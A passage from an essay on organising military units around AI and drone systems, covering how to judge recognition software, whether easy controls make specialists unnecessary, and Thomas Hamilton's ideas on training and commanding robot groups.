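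Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 bombs. One program finds 60 of those 70, so it adds nothing. Another finds only 20 bombs, but all of them are among the 30 that soldiers miss, so it raises the total to 90. A buyer who compares only the programs' own scores will choose the first. An experienced operator can point out that that program finds nothing his soldiers would have missed.

Some soldiers can now make repairs themselves. The U.S. Army's *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers* describes a new specialty for soldiers who write software, whom the Army wants to pair with AI specialists. Small purchases can also be quick, and Gourgues says that when drones steered through a cable appeared, he could buy one and have it in front of students within a week or two. But a unit that rewrites its own recognition software creates a version nobody else has tested. Specialists should be free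 to build tools and propose changes, but a separate tester should approve anything that alters how a weapon behaves.

### Would easier controls make specialists unnecessary?

If a guardsman can learn to command a Black Hawk in less than an hour, an army might do better to spend its money on good tablets than on a corps of specialists. This objection is partly right, because easier controls save weeks of training and let a unit replace an injured operator quickly. If the controls keep improving, many operators could be ordinary soldiers, and the corps could be smaller.

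They do much less for the other jobs. A tablet will not show how two software versions compare in fog or whether a colonel's plan depends too heavily on a drone. Developers could add explanations to the screen, but Ryseff says experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. He argues persuasively that an explanation describes how the machine reached its answer, which does not help someone who has no other way to tell whether the answer is right. He recommends that soldiers learn a machine's habits by using it repeatedly in realistic exercises. That supports practice for everyone who supervises machines, whatever their job title, so it is only a partial argument for specialists.

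An army can test by experiment whether it needs specialists. It could give ordinary soldiers an hour with the tablet, then put them and trained specialists through the same simulator sessions, which should include hidden errors, jamming and a recent update. It could then compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct actions each group stops. If the scores are equal, the army should give the specialists other work.

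### Do robots need their own kind of unit?

Thomas Hamilton, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, thinks the change will go much further than a few new occupations. In *How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots*, a 2020 essay for War on the Rocks, he argues that military ranks and doctrine evolved to manage the complexity of human behaviour. Robots that learn will behave in ways that nobody designed or has seen before. He says the old methods will therefore probably remain necessary but are unlikely to be enough.

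Hamilton imagines several hundred underwater robots swimming up a river when an enemy spots and attacks them. Someone has to decide whether they retreat. Because communications are poor, the decision will likely fall to one of the robots, and the others must know whose orders are legitimate. Hamilton concludes that robots need a hierarchy. The example supports a more modest conclusion, because a person could decide in advance which robot leads, which one takes over if it is lost, and when the group must turn back. These instructions belong in the lost-link part of a good order and do not require robots to hold rank.

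His argument about training is stronger. An infantry battalion spends most of its peacetime bringing each soldier up to standard and has to start again with every recruit, whereas a force can copy the software of one experienced robot to all the others. Except on deployment, people in a robot unit would therefore spend little time on the machines themselves and much more on training and testing the software. If he is right, the corps of 600 should contain a larger share of testers and trainers than an ordinary unit.

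Copying also means that every robot shares the same faults. Hamilton compares this to groupthink and suggests a library of different "personalities", his word for patterns of behaviour that come from different training. Variety could keep one enemy trick from defeating a whole group, but it adds to the testing. With monthly updates, testers make 12 comparisons a year for one version and 60 for five. Operators would also need to know each robot's habits.

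Hamilton calls much of this speculation and offers no experimental evidence for it. He does not say what the new organisation should look like, because he thinks nobody can know yet. He proposes putting robot units on test ranges where they can operate continuously, so that commanders learn before a war what the machines can do. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit is a step in that direction, although its exercise lasted only several days.
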